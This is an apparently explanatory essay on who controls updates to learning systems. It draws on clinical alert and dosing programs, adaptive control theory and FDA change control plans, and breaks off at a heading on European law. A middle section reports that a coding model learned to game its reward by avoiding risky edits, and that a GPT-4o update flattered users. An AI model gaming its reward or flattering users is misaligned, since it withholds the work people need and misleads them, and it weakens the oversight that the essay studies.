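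A doctor who decides whether to act on a program's warnings influences its updates but does not control them. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto uses a program called CHARTwatch to warn staff that a patient may deteriorate. If staff respond and prevent the deterioration, the records show a warning followed by no bad outcome. A program retrained on those records may learn that such patients are safe.

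*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) used 100 consecutive CHARTwatch alerts to estimate how often this happens, then simulated repeated retraining. Each retraining changed AUC, a measure of how well a program ranks patients by risk, by less than 2 percent, but the effect accumulated over time. It may help to remove from the training data patients who had an alert and no bad outcome. As with the thresholds, only someone with update authority can do that.

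The CURATE.AI trial gave people more control. Its patient, an 80-year-old man with a rare blood cancer, took ibrutinib for 26 four-week cycles. After a cycle, the program paired the dose with the change in a protein in his blood and recalculated his response curve. When COVID-19 interrupted his treatment in the ninth cycle, the team excluded the data from cycles 9 to 11, which the illness might have distorted. The team then used the twelfth cycle to check that the old curve still predicted his response.

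The trial's protocol, *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*, added anticipatory control by limiting the program's recommendations to a dose range that the clinical investigator had set beforehand, normally 50 to 100 percent of the standard dose. An update could change the recommended dose only within that range.

The doctors accepted 22 of the 23 recommendations they considered relevant, which Blasiak and colleagues take as a sign of strong agreement. The acceptance rate is weak evidence of how well the doctors' review worked, because from the fourteenth cycle the recommendations mostly matched the standard dose adjusted for what the patient could tolerate, leaving little to reject. The trial team also had weeks between updates to a single patient's curve. A hospital whose program retrains every night for all its patients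 would have to find time for the same checks some other way.

### Who is helping whom

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) ask in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* whether the AI or the human is in charge. In one example, a program recommends videos, and people correct it when it shows something inappropriate. The program takes the corrections into account but still chooses the videos. In another, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and a program warns that the patient has diabetes. The physician may respond that relieving acute pain matters more, or may change the prescription if they had not known about the diabetes. Either way, the physician decides, and could treat patients without the program.

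Natarajan and colleagues call the video recommender "human-in-the-loop" and the physician's program "AI-in-the-loop", which is confusing alongside Baum and Laux's terminology. For Baum and Laux, the physician is in the loop because no prescription exists without a physician, while a person who corrects the recommender is at most on the loop.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that accuracy is a reasonable measure when the AI decides, but that when a human decides, evaluators should look at what the human and the AI achieve together, such as better health for patients. An AI that decides can go wrong because the people advising it are mistaken or malicious, so its designers need to judge those people's credibility. When a human decides, they may also misread the AI's output, so clear explanations become more important.

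The two kinds often occur within one job. Checking for drug interactions is well defined enough to automate, but it is part of diagnosis and treatment, which a physician should direct. Even a single task can be hard to classify. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as automation and add that humans confirm the transactions the AI flags. If the bank cannot block a payment without that confirmation, the human decides whether to block it, and the AI only selects which payments the human sees.

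Their distinction does not settle who may change the rules. In both examples the AI system updates its constraints based on what the human tells it. The physician who explains that the pain is acute is deciding about one patient. If the program generalises from the reply, it may warn other physicians less often about giving steroids to diabetic patients, a change that nobody in the example approves.

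An update can also change how useful the human's contribution is. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people and AI systems working together. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where the human was better than the AI and to reduce it where the AI was better. If that pattern holds for a particular hospital, an update that makes its program better than its doctors could make a previously helpful gate harmful, even though neither the doctors nor the procedure has changed.

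### Whether a learning loop provides oversight

Wilson and colleagues object to the loop metaphor. In Sheridan's remote-controlled machines, readings travelled back to the operator and instructions travelled out to the machine, so the path was a loop. Most decision programs have no such return path. A bank's program may gather information about a loan applicant from several sources and issue a decision without sending anything back to those sources. The phrase "in the loop" also confuses being informed with having control. Someone who is "in the loop" at work hears about events but normally doesn't have to act. Companies that advertise a human in the loop can suggest that a person controls the system when that person is only informed about it, a practice that Wilson and colleagues call *humanwashing*.

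They accept that one kind of system, interactive machine learning, does contain a loop, in which people give feedback, the program improves, and people respond to the improved version. But they insist that these loops "are not designed to provide oversight". They add that these systems are far from use in consequential settings, and that discussion of deployed systems should assume a program trained beforehand.

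Baum and Laux seem to take the opposite view, since they count retraining after a review as corrective control. Two systems that learned from their users' reactions provide a test.

Cursor, a programming software company, retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests the new version and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply without intervention, but staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

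Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes, in effect, a bug report. Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in this case it didn't. Users kept giving feedback while the fault grew, and someone found it only by watching a different measure, the share of responses with edits.

The second system is ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had kept such behaviour in check.

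OpenAI's staff reviewed this update before its release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but the company released it because the standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. The problem was clear by the third day after the rollout began. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. The review failed partly because it counted users' approval in favour of release, when the same kind of evidence had helped to produce the fault during training.

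Both cases support Wilson and colleagues' claim about learning loops. In each, the system learned from people's reactions and developed a fault that those reactions did not correct in time. Staff corrected the fault by examining the results and then changing the reward or restoring an older model. This is the asynchronous control that Baum and Laux describe. Retraining can therefore be corrective when somebody reviews the system and chooses to retrain it for that purpose, but the argument does not extend to people who only supply feedback.

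Baum and Laux's definition of a person on the loop is a little too broad here. It includes anyone who can intervene to modify the process itself, so it could include a user whose thumbs-down changes a model very slightly. Their stricter definition of an overseer excludes this user, who has no preparation for the role and may not know that the rating will become training data.

Composer learns from use, so Wilson and colleagues' assumption that deployed systems do not is out of date. They may have had more consequential settings than coding in mind, but CURATE.AI revised its recommendations during cancer treatment, using blood tests instead of ratings. Their warning matters more as such systems spread, because a company could present its users' feedback as human oversight of the updates.

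### Questions for a real system

To place a real system in the table, it is best to take one person or team at a time and ask:

1. *Which decision is this, and when does it take effect?* A program's recommendation and a doctor's prescription are separate decisions. So are placing a patient on an alert list and treating that patient.
2. *What happens to the decision if this person does nothing?* If it cannot take effect, the person has a gate. If it can, the person has a switch only if there is enough time and information to use it.
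3. *What can change the decision rule?* Model parameters are the obvious candidate, but alert thresholds and stored notes can change it too. The choice of training data and rewards determines what the next rule will be.
4. *If everyone went home tonight, could a different rule be running tomorrow?* If so, nobody has a gate on updates. An automatic test that blocks bad versions may be valuable, but a gate is a human act.
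5. *Who can stop or reverse an update, and how would they find out about it?* The heating technician could reset the gain at any time, but had no reason to do so until the rooms overheated.
6. *Whose behaviour does the system learn from?* These people influence the updates, and they should know it even if they have no authority over them.
7. *What difference has this person made?* Wilson and colleagues recommend looking for evidence that human involvement has an effect. Refused decisions and reversed updates are a start, but someone also has to check whether the refusals were right and how many bad cases got through.

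## Testing whether learning can be separated from deciding

It is convenient to let an operator control a system's decisions and a developer control its updates. The division works if each can do the job without following the other's loop closely, which depends on three conditions:

- *Learning is much slower than deciding.* The rule then stays almost constant while the decision loop settles, and the operator can treat it as fixed.
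- *The system can act on its estimates as if they were true.* Engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. The decision loop then needs only the current estimate and can ignore how uncertain it is.
- *Decisions do not shape the data that the system learns from.* If they do, whoever makes the decisions also influences the updates.

The heating controller easily meets the condition on speed, but it still learned the wrong gain from a broken boiler. It sets the valve about 10,000 times for each change of gain, and a house's temperature settles in hours rather than weeks.

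### Slow learning in the wrong direction

Engineers like slow learning because it lets them analyse one loop at a time. In a method called *averaging*, they hold the rule fixed, work out how the decision loop behaves under it, and average the updates that this behaviour would produce. The average shows which way the rule will move. According to Åström's *Adaptive Control - A Perspective* (1989), the method often gives a good approximation even when learning is fairly fast.

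Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, used averaging to find out when slow learning is stable. Their result applies to a process that is already stable and needs only gradual adjustment. The signal that drives the learning is a mixture of waves, and φₖ stands for the strength of the wave with frequency ωₖ. H describes how the process responds at each frequency. For a single parameter, learning is stable if

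Σ |φₖ|² Re H(jωₖ) > 0

When the response lags behind the wave by less than 90 degrees, Re H is positive and the updates reduce the error. A lag between 90 and 270 degrees makes Re H negative, and the updates then increase the error. Learning is therefore stable only if the waves that reduce the error outweigh those that increase it.

This condition does not depend on the size of the learning steps. Once the steps are small enough for averaging to work, reducing them further only delays a drift in the wrong direction. The proof also assumes the driving signal does not depend on the parameters, so it already relies on the condition about data.

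In an example from Åström's 1989 paper, a small change in the command signal's frequency determines whether a controller's learning settles. The controller adjusts a gain whose correct value is 1.0, using a model that leaves out a small delay in the process. Its learning rule multiplies the error by the command signal. When the command is a wave of 3.9 radians per second, the process lags by about 89 degrees and the gain settles at 21.5. At 4.1 radians per second, the lag is about 91 degrees and the gain does not settle. The older MIT rule, which multiplies the error by the model's output instead, gives gains of 1.06 and 1.07 in the same two tests.

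With a perfect model, the rule that fails here is stable at any learning speed, while the MIT rule can become unstable if it learns too fast. A developer who tested both on a perfect model would choose the one that performs worse on a real process.

### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. To do so, they assumed that the controller's model is at least as complex as the real process, but every physical process has some very fast behaviour that models leave out.

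Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when the assumption fails. They simulated a simple process and added dynamics about 15 times faster, which were missing from the controller's model. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output. In one run, they held the command at 2.0 and added a small, regular ripple to the measurement. The output appeared to settle, with only a steady ripple left, but the feedback gain kept growing until the whole system became unstable.

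The learning rule itself causes this drift. If k is the strength of the feedback, the rule is

dk/dt = measured output × error

Let n be the ripple that remains once the output has settled around 2. The measured output is then 2 + n and the error is n, so the gain k changes at the rate 2n + n². The 2n term averages to zero because the ripple does. But n² is never negative, so the gain rises without end. For a wave of amplitude A, it rises by A²/2 per second on average.

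In the simulation the gain k began at 0.65, and the equations imply that the loop becomes unstable when k reaches about 17. If the remaining ripple had an amplitude of 0.1, k would rise by 0.005 per second and reach that level in nearly an hour. Halving the amplitude would make this take four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues stress that a smaller disturbance postpones the instability but does not prevent it. A wave at 16.1 radians per second, where the process lags by 180 degrees, made the system unstable much sooner.

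Engineers disagreed about how much this proved. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983), an earlier version of the work, concluded that existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods unless someone removed the fault. The milder 1985 version accepted their use where a known stable backup controller or another safety net could guarantee stability.

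In a commentary printed with the later version, Åström attributed the problem to the data. A constant command contains only enough information to determine one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of gains produce the same output, so the ripple could move the gains from one such pair to another without any visible effect. A command that varied slowly and strongly enough would determine both gains. Where the normal commands don't vary like that, Åström suggested adding small perturbations or switching the learning off, on the common-sense principle "don't fit a model to bad data".

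Åström's explanation accounts well for the constant-command runs and suggests a remedy. But Kokotovic and colleagues proved that variation at the wrong frequencies can itself cause drift. Rohrs and colleagues also warn that even with enough variation, a controller may tolerate only a very small error in its model.

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe the research that followed, in which engineers either required richer command signals or modified the learning rules. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, treats the counterexample as one of several failures that theorists can now explain and avoid. The counterexample therefore does not rule out adaptive control, but it does show that someone has to watch the gains as well as the output, because an operator who watches only the output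 may have no warning that the rule is going wrong.

### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Almost all adaptive algorithms in use rely on certainty equivalence, so the controller acts on an estimate the same way whether it comes from three readings or three thousand.

Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, notes that this policy is optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs, provided that the parameters are known. If they are unknown, the policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, because an action then affects how much information the controller will have later.

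Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured the loss in a small example. A controller has two chances to push a quantity x towards zero:

next x = 0.7x + bu + 3.5 + noise

The controller sets the input u using an estimate of b, the effect of each unit of input. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The penalty grows with the square of x and, more gently, with the square of u. The researchers simulated each policy 10,000 times.

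| Best guess of b | First input under certainty equivalence | Best first input | Cost under certainty equivalence | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.30 | 2.46 | 17.18 | 12.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 24.10 | 17.60 |

When the best guess for b is −0.5, certainty equivalence makes the input too large. The true value could easily be positive, and then a large input would push x the wrong way. When the best guess is zero, the method errs in the other direction and applies no input, since one would probably have no effect and be wasted. But an input of zero reveals nothing about b, so the controller's estimate is no better at its second attempt. In both cases the loss is about 37 percent above the minimum.

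The loss was smaller when the researchers penalized inputs more heavily in the case with a guess of −0.5. Certainty equivalence then performed only about 5 percent worse than the best policy. The more elaborate algorithms they tested did not consistently outperform the simple ones. A developer can reasonably use certainty equivalence after checking that a plausible error in the estimate would not change the action much.

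The same problem arises when a person makes the final decision. A doctor who receives a recommended dose of 7 mg can't tell whether the program would have recommended 4 mg on slightly different evidence. The doctor needs to know when the estimate is weak so that they, instead of the program, can be cautious.

### Actions that steer and probe

In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum coined the term *dual control* for the problem of choosing actions that also produce information. Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited* sums up the idea as "probing as well as directing".

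A simple calculation shows what probing buys. Suppose a process responds to an input u according to

y = bu + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The usual least-squares estimate of b is Σuy / Σu², and its standard error is

1 / √(Σu²)

With 100 inputs of size 0.1, the sum of squares is 1 and the standard error is 1.0. With 100 inputs of size 1, the sum of squares is 100 and the standard error is 0.1. If the true value of b is 0.5, the small inputs don't reliably establish even its sign, while the large ones give an estimate accurate to about ±0.2. A controller restricted to inputs of 0.1 would need 10,000 of them to reach the same precision.

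This puts good control and good learning in conflict. An operator who keeps a process steady with small corrections is doing the job well, but the records from that period give the system little to learn from. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that too much attention to either control or learning can spoil the other.

Large inputs don't help a controller learn their effect on a quantity if it chooses them in response to that quantity. In the house, the valve opens further whenever the rooms are cold. A program that compared valve openings with room temperatures would find that wider openings go with colder rooms, and might estimate that hot water cools the house. To measure the effect properly, someone has to move the valve for a reason unrelated to the temperature, for example by opening it an extra ten points at randomly chosen hours.

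Sometimes a controller can learn only by probing. Rantzer gives the example of an antenna that must point at a target but measures only the strength of the signal. The strength shows how far off the antenna is but not in which direction, so the controller has to move the antenna and check whether the signal improves, even though the first move may make reception worse.

How much probing is worthwhile depends on what the designer wants to guarantee. Rantzer's *Dual Control* analyses a system whose controller doesn't know whether its input pushes the right way or the opposite way. Under a modest requirement for robustness, the best policy is to act on the more likely direction with a gain of 0.63. Under a stricter requirement, the controller should use a gain of 1.3 until the evidence is clear, since the stronger action reveals the direction faster.

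Designers can rarely calculate the best mixture of steering and probing. Wittenmark explains in *Adaptive dual control* (2002) that the exact solution takes too much computation, so designers often start with a cautious controller and then have to choose how much probing to add.

That choice affects both the developer, who wants better data, and the operator, who has to deal with the disturbance. With the relay auto-tuner, the operator approves the disturbance by pressing a button. A continuously learning controller needs an equivalent form of approval. The developer can propose the size and timing of the probes, but the person responsible for the process should approve them in advance and be able to stop them. The operator also needs to know when a probe is under way, or it will look like a fault.

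### Bursting after a long quiet period

A system that keeps learning from uninformative data can run well for a long time and then suddenly swing out of control, which engineers call *bursting*.

Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, describe how estimates usually drift. The estimates soon reach values that fit the records, but many other values fit equally well. In one of their examples, the input is constant, so the records determine only the ratio b/(1 + a) and not a and b separately. The true values, a = 0.7 and b = 0.7, give a ratio of 0.41, but so do a = 0 and b = 0.41. Noise slowly moves the estimates from one such pair to another while the output remains normal.

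If the estimates drift close to values that imply the input barely affects the process, the controller compensates with violent changes to the input. These changes finally produce informative data, which bring the estimates back to sensible values. The process then settles, and the drift starts again.

Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reproduces a related kind of burst with only two equations. The process is

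next y = 1.5y + a + u

and the controller's model leaves out the constant a. The controller estimates the coefficient, whose true value is 1.5, and tries to hold y at 1. Suppose a is 0.9. If the estimate is exactly right, y settles at 1.9, well off target. If the estimate is 2.4, y settles at exactly 1. The learning therefore moves the estimate from the right value to the wrong one, and the output improves as it does so.

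At an estimate of 2.4, the system overshoots each time it corrects a disturbance, but each overshoot is 0.9 times the size of the last, so it slowly settles. If a is larger than about 0.95, the overshoots grow instead. Once y is swinging widely, the missing constant has little effect, so the estimate moves back towards 1.5 and the swings stop. The output is then off target again, and the estimate resumes its slow climb.

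An operator who sees only y would judge this system to be at its best shortly before a burst. A long record of good performance is weak evidence of safety here, because the drift happens while performance is good. Hovd and Bitmead simulated another controller for nearly two million steps. Without any remedy, its estimates drifted, but it controlled the process about as well as a version whose estimates did not.

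Random noise can cause bursts too. In another of Åström's models, the controller learns from noisy sensor readings, so the noise affects its coefficients. The output then makes mostly small movements and occasional large ones, and if the noise is strong enough, the variance of the output is infinite. In that case, no quiet period, however long, gives a reliable estimate of how large the next burst could be.

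Engineers have several remedies, each with a drawback. A *dead zone* stops the updates while the model's error is small, which slows the drift but leaves the model less accurate. *Leakage* continually pulls the estimates towards reference values chosen by the designer. It can eliminate bursting if it is strong enough, but it also biases the estimates unless the designer happened to choose good values. Hovd and Bitmead propose applying leakage only where the data are uninformative, which avoids most of the bias. They add that a burst can still occur at the start, before the estimates have settled.

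Varying the reference signal more also helps, but Espana and Praly (1993) showed that bursts can persist if the varied signal has too little energy. All these measures depend on a setting that somebody chooses, such as the width of the dead zone or the reference values. Anyone who can change that setting, including a commissioning engineer, holds a good deal of update authority.

### When treatment makes a correct warning look wrong

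In medicine, staff often act on a prediction to prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose a program correctly warns that 100 patients will come to harm without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent harm in 60, so the records show 100 warnings and 40 harms. A developer who retrains the program on these records without accounting for treatment will count the other 60 warnings as false alarms.

The retrained program would estimate the risk for such patients at 40 percent instead of 100. If it warns staff only when its estimate is at least 50 percent, it will not warn them about the next 100 patients like these. The table shows what happens if the program retrains on all the records so far after each group of 100, and staff treat patients only after a warning.

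| Group | Warned? | Patients harmed | Share harmed in all records so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 40 | 40% |
| 2 | No | 100 | 70% |
| 3 | Yes | 40 | 60% |
| 4 | Yes | 40 | 55% |
| 5 | Yes | 40 | 52% |
| 6 | Yes | 40 | 50% |
| 7 | Yes | 40 | 49% |
| 8 | No | 100 | 55% |

The pattern continues, and one group in every six gets no warning. Like a burst, each lapse follows a period of good results and produces the data that temporarily correct it. Staff cannot stop the cycle by responding more carefully to warnings, because better treatment makes the recorded risk fall faster and the lapses more frequent.

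A real hospital would have patients at many levels of risk, and its program would probably change more gradually, as CHARTwatch did in Colacci and colleagues' simulations. Adam and colleagues' simulation of palliative care showed the opposite error, a false warning that appears to come true. The direction of the error depends on whether the response to a warning prevents the predicted event or causes it.

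The remedy already mentioned for CHARTwatch, removing patients who had a warning and no bad outcome, works perfectly in the example, leaving 40 patients who all came to harm. But suppose only 80 of the 100 warnings were correct. Treatment prevents harm to 48 patients, 32 are harmed, and 20 were never in danger. Removing everyone who came to no harm again leaves only harmed patients, so the program estimates the risk at 100 percent when it is really 80, and it can no longer learn from its genuine false alarms.

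A better method uses what is known about the treatment. If every warned patient received it, then

risk without treatment = recorded harm rate / (1 − share of harms prevented)

If 32 percent of treated patients are harmed and treatment prevents 60 percent of harms, the risk without treatment is 32/0.4, or 80 percent. To calculate this, the developer needs a reliable figure for the effect of treatment, perhaps from a clinical trial, and needs to know which patients the staff treated.

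The hospital could also measure the risk directly by withholding some warnings at random, which is a probe in Feldbaum's sense. Among the original 100 patients, withholding ten warnings would lead to ten harms instead of four. Few hospitals would accept six avoidable harms to get better training data, and the developer has no standing to accept them on the patients' behalf.

Anderson describes a more general form of the problem. A model that engineers identify while one controller is running is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so controller changes based on it may make the system unstable. Similarly, hospital records describe patients under the care they received while the old program was in use. A new program that changes their care changes the conditions under which its predictions were accurate.

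### Overrides as training data

An operator's corrections can enter the training data directly. Suppose a program recommends 7 mg of a drug and the doctor prescribes 5 mg. The system stores the patient's test results together with the final dose, and the next retraining treats 5 mg as the correct answer. The doctor meant to make one decision and has also taught the program something about every similar patient. (A language-model agent that writes notes about its user's corrections does much the same thing in words.)

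A doctor may correctly lower a patient's dose because of surgery the next morning, when nobody has entered the surgery in the fields the program reads. The program can learn only that a patient with those test results needed less of the drug, so it may recommend too little for people who are not having surgery.

The record also does not show what would have happened at 7 mg. If the patient does well on 5 mg, the override looks justified even if the higher dose would have worked better. The program can then learn to agree with the doctors without learning which doses help patients.

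Approvals also serve as training data. Suppose 10 out of 100 dose recommendations are wrong, and a busy doctor checks one in five closely enough to catch an error. On average, the doctor corrects two wrong doses and approves the other eight. From the record, the program appears to be right 98 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90. If the developer retrains on the final doses, the eight approved errors become examples of correct practice. This weakens the case for relying on human approval of decisions to safeguard updates, because careless approval harms both the decisions and the updates.

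Excluding all overrides from the training data would protect the program from misleading exceptions, but it would also discard the corrections that most need attention. A developer could instead let the doctor change a dose and separately report that the program's advice is wrong for similar patients. Someone authorized to update the program would review these reports before they became training data. Doctors have little time and will answer a long form hastily, so a changed dose should count as a one-time decision unless the doctor marks it as a general correction.

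### What to check before dividing the roles

These questions test whether one person can safely control the system's decisions while another controls its updates. Whoever answers them needs to have seen the system's records, not only its design.

| Question | Sign of trouble | Consequence for the roles |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision loop settle before the next update? | The rule changes while the process is still responding to the last change | One person or team needs authority over both loops |
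| Would slower learning lead to a better rule? | In a test at half the speed, the same fault appears later | The developer must change the learning method, since extra time for the operator won't cure it |
| Can the rule drift while results look good? | Parameters keep moving after the output has settled | Someone must watch the parameters and be able to stop the learning |
| Would a small error in the estimate change the action? | Moving the estimate by one standard error reverses or doubles the action | The person who approves decisions needs to see the uncertainty |
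| Do routine decisions vary enough to learn from? | Very different rules fit the records equally well | The developer stops the learning, or the person running the process approves probes |
| Do decisions alter the outcomes in the records? | The records omit what staff did after a warning | Staff must record their actions, and whoever prepares the training data needs formal update authority |
| Do overrides and approvals become training data? | Operators don't know that the system learns from them | Operators need a way to mark exceptions, and a reviewer decides which corrections to use |

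The heated house passes most of these tests in an ordinary week, but unusual weeks cause problems, such as when the boiler broke or when the caretaker closed the valve for an evening. The developer isn't in the building and cannot recognise such weeks from temperatures alone. The housing company can still leave the valve to the caretaker and the learning method to the developer, provided that the caretaker can cancel a week's update by marking the week as abnormal. This gives some authority over updates to the caretaker, the only person who knows enough to use it in time.

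## Choosing how updates are authorised

A caretaker who marks a week as abnormal cancels one update in the heated house. All the other updates take effect because the developer decided in advance that they could. Organisations authorise updates in other ways too, and most of their methods resemble one of three arrangements:

- *Approval of every release.* The system stays frozen until somebody approves a new version.
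- *A pre-authorised change plan.* An approver agrees beforehand which updates the developer may make and which tests each must pass.
- *Self-updating within fixed bounds.* The system changes its own rule, within limits that people have set.

| | Approval of every release | Pre-authorised change plan | Self-updating within fixed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who proposes an update** | The developer | The developer, from the changes listed in the plan | The system |
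| **Who tests it** | The developer, who gives the evidence to the approver | The developer, using the tests in the plan | The system, using automatic tests that the developer wrote |
| **Who approves it** | A regulator or the deploying organisation | The regulator approves the plan, and the developer releases each update that passes | People approve the bounds, but nobody approves the individual update |
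| **Who can reverse it** | The developer, by restoring the previous release | The developer, on conditions that the plan should state | Anyone with access to the stored versions, or the system itself |

The arrangements can overlap. For example, a regulator may approve a change plan that lets the software install its own updates, in which case nobody approves each update individually.

### Approving every release

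When a system stays frozen between releases, the approver can test the same rule that patients or passengers will encounter. Operators can learn its weaknesses, and what they learn stays true until the next release. These advantages matter most when errors are severe, slow to detect and avoidable by keeping a version that already works well. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, a bad rule could kill hundreds of people, and near-collisions are too rare to reveal quickly that a new version is worse. The FAA's requirement that each new version of a learned system go through safety assurance makes sense there.

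In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). For smaller changes, the manufacturer only has to keep records or report them later. It therefore still makes many updates alone, and also makes the first judgement about which ones are small.

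The main drawback of requiring approval before an update is delay. One type of application for changing a high-risk medical device is called the 180-day supplement, after its review period, and patients continue to receive the old version during the review. Slow approval also gives developers a reason to submit improvements in batches, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a later fault.

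A required approval can fail to stop a bad update, as it did with the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. An approver who sees only the developer's tests may have little basis for disagreeing with the developer.

### Agreeing the changes in advance

In the US, a manufacturer can submit what the FDA calls a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for a medical device. Once the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without applying again, so most of the regulator's work happens at the beginning. Congress added a section on these plans to the law on medical devices in December 2022.

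The FDA first issued its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA's 2025 version has final status and keeps the same three parts, while the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which covers devices more generally, was still a draft in May 2026. Neither document binds manufacturers as the law does. According to the 2024 text, a plan should contain:

1. *A description of modifications*, which lists each planned change and the performance expected after it. It also states how often updates will occur, whether people or software will install them, and whether every device will receive the same update.
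2. *A modification protocol*, which explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks before it has any results.
3. *An impact assessment*, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. To pass, a new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's. The retrained model passes, so the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and releases it without a new application.

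In another version of the story, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan contains no method for testing it. The manufacturer therefore has to apply again, even though the new ability may be an improvement.

Comparing each update with the original device matters because small losses can add up. Suppose the original detects 90 percent of unstable patients, the margin allows a loss of 2 percentage points, and each update loses 1.5 points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five such updates would all pass, and sensitivity would fall to 82.5 percent. If it compared each version with the original, the second update would fail because sensitivity would have dropped to 87 percent. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the latest one.

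A plan authorises a method as well as a result. In another example, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer does this retraining but has to use a different standard from the protocol's for deciding which settings were correct, so it needs a new application.

If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable because a test can fail due to a broken server, but a manufacturer that wants to release an update has an incentive to find such a cause. Someone outside the development team should therefore review any repeated test.

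The guidance is weaker on reversing updates. It includes questions about whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version, "if applicable", and whether users can opt out of an update. These are points for manufacturers to consider, so a hospital that wants to be able to restore an earlier version or decline an update should settle this in the purchase contract.

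The FDA recommends that a device's labelling tell users that the device has a plan and, after an update, describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. This would give doctors much of what Hatherley wanted from an update card.

Change plans work best for routine improvements that the developer can foresee and test well. In the FDA's example of software that analyses skin lesions, the plan covers any ordinary camera above a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two smartphones without applying again, but a thermal camera or a version for patients to use themselves would need a new application. The regulator examines the method once, and patients get later improvements sooner.

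But a plan's tests can detect only the failures that someone anticipated. The emergency-department update that Siddappa and colleagues studied failed on patients without laboratory results, yet it would have passed the tests in a plan that measured only overall performance. The FDA recommends testing high-risk subgroups, but the developer would have to recognise patients with missing results as one.

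Manufacturers have good reason to stay within their plans. Departing from the plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can ask a court to stop its sale. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

### Letting the system update itself

Some updates are too frequent for anyone to approve one by one. A controller that compensates for wear may recalculate its parameters many times an hour, and a person who had to approve each change would soon be approving them without checking. Other updates differ from site to site, and a developer with 500 hospital customers could hardly review a separate version for each hospital every week.

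RAPS's textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar argument about fast actions. In robotic eye surgery, a person may have too little time and information to intervene safely. The chapter recommends continuous oversight and periodic review of results, for single patients or groups. The same reasoning applies to fast updates, but a bad update affects every patient treated until someone removes it, so the system also needs limits on what it can change.

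In the heated house, the developer could limit the gain to 80 and any weekly change to 15. The first three updates would be the same as before. When the boiler breaks down in the fourth week, the gain would rise from 46.1 to 61.1 instead of 141. This update would still be a mistake, but a mild one, since the gain was already rising towards 80.

These limits protect the house only if every gain up to 80 is safe. If a contractor later fits radiators that heat the rooms faster, 80 may be too high, and someone has to remember to lower the limit. Limits on separate parameters can also allow dangerous combinations of values that are each within their limits. It is often safer to also limit the action, as the CURATE.AI trial did with its dose range.

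The FDA will consider change plans that include automatic updates, but it warns that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for the permitted range of updates. According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official told an advisory committee in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, although it had authorised change plans for other AI devices.

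Developers may also build on a model that another company can change. A hospital and a device maker could agree on careful bounds for their own updates and still receive an unplanned one from the model's supplier. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying general model as well as the manufacturer's own. It sets no policy, and the comment period closed on October 19.

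### What European law allows

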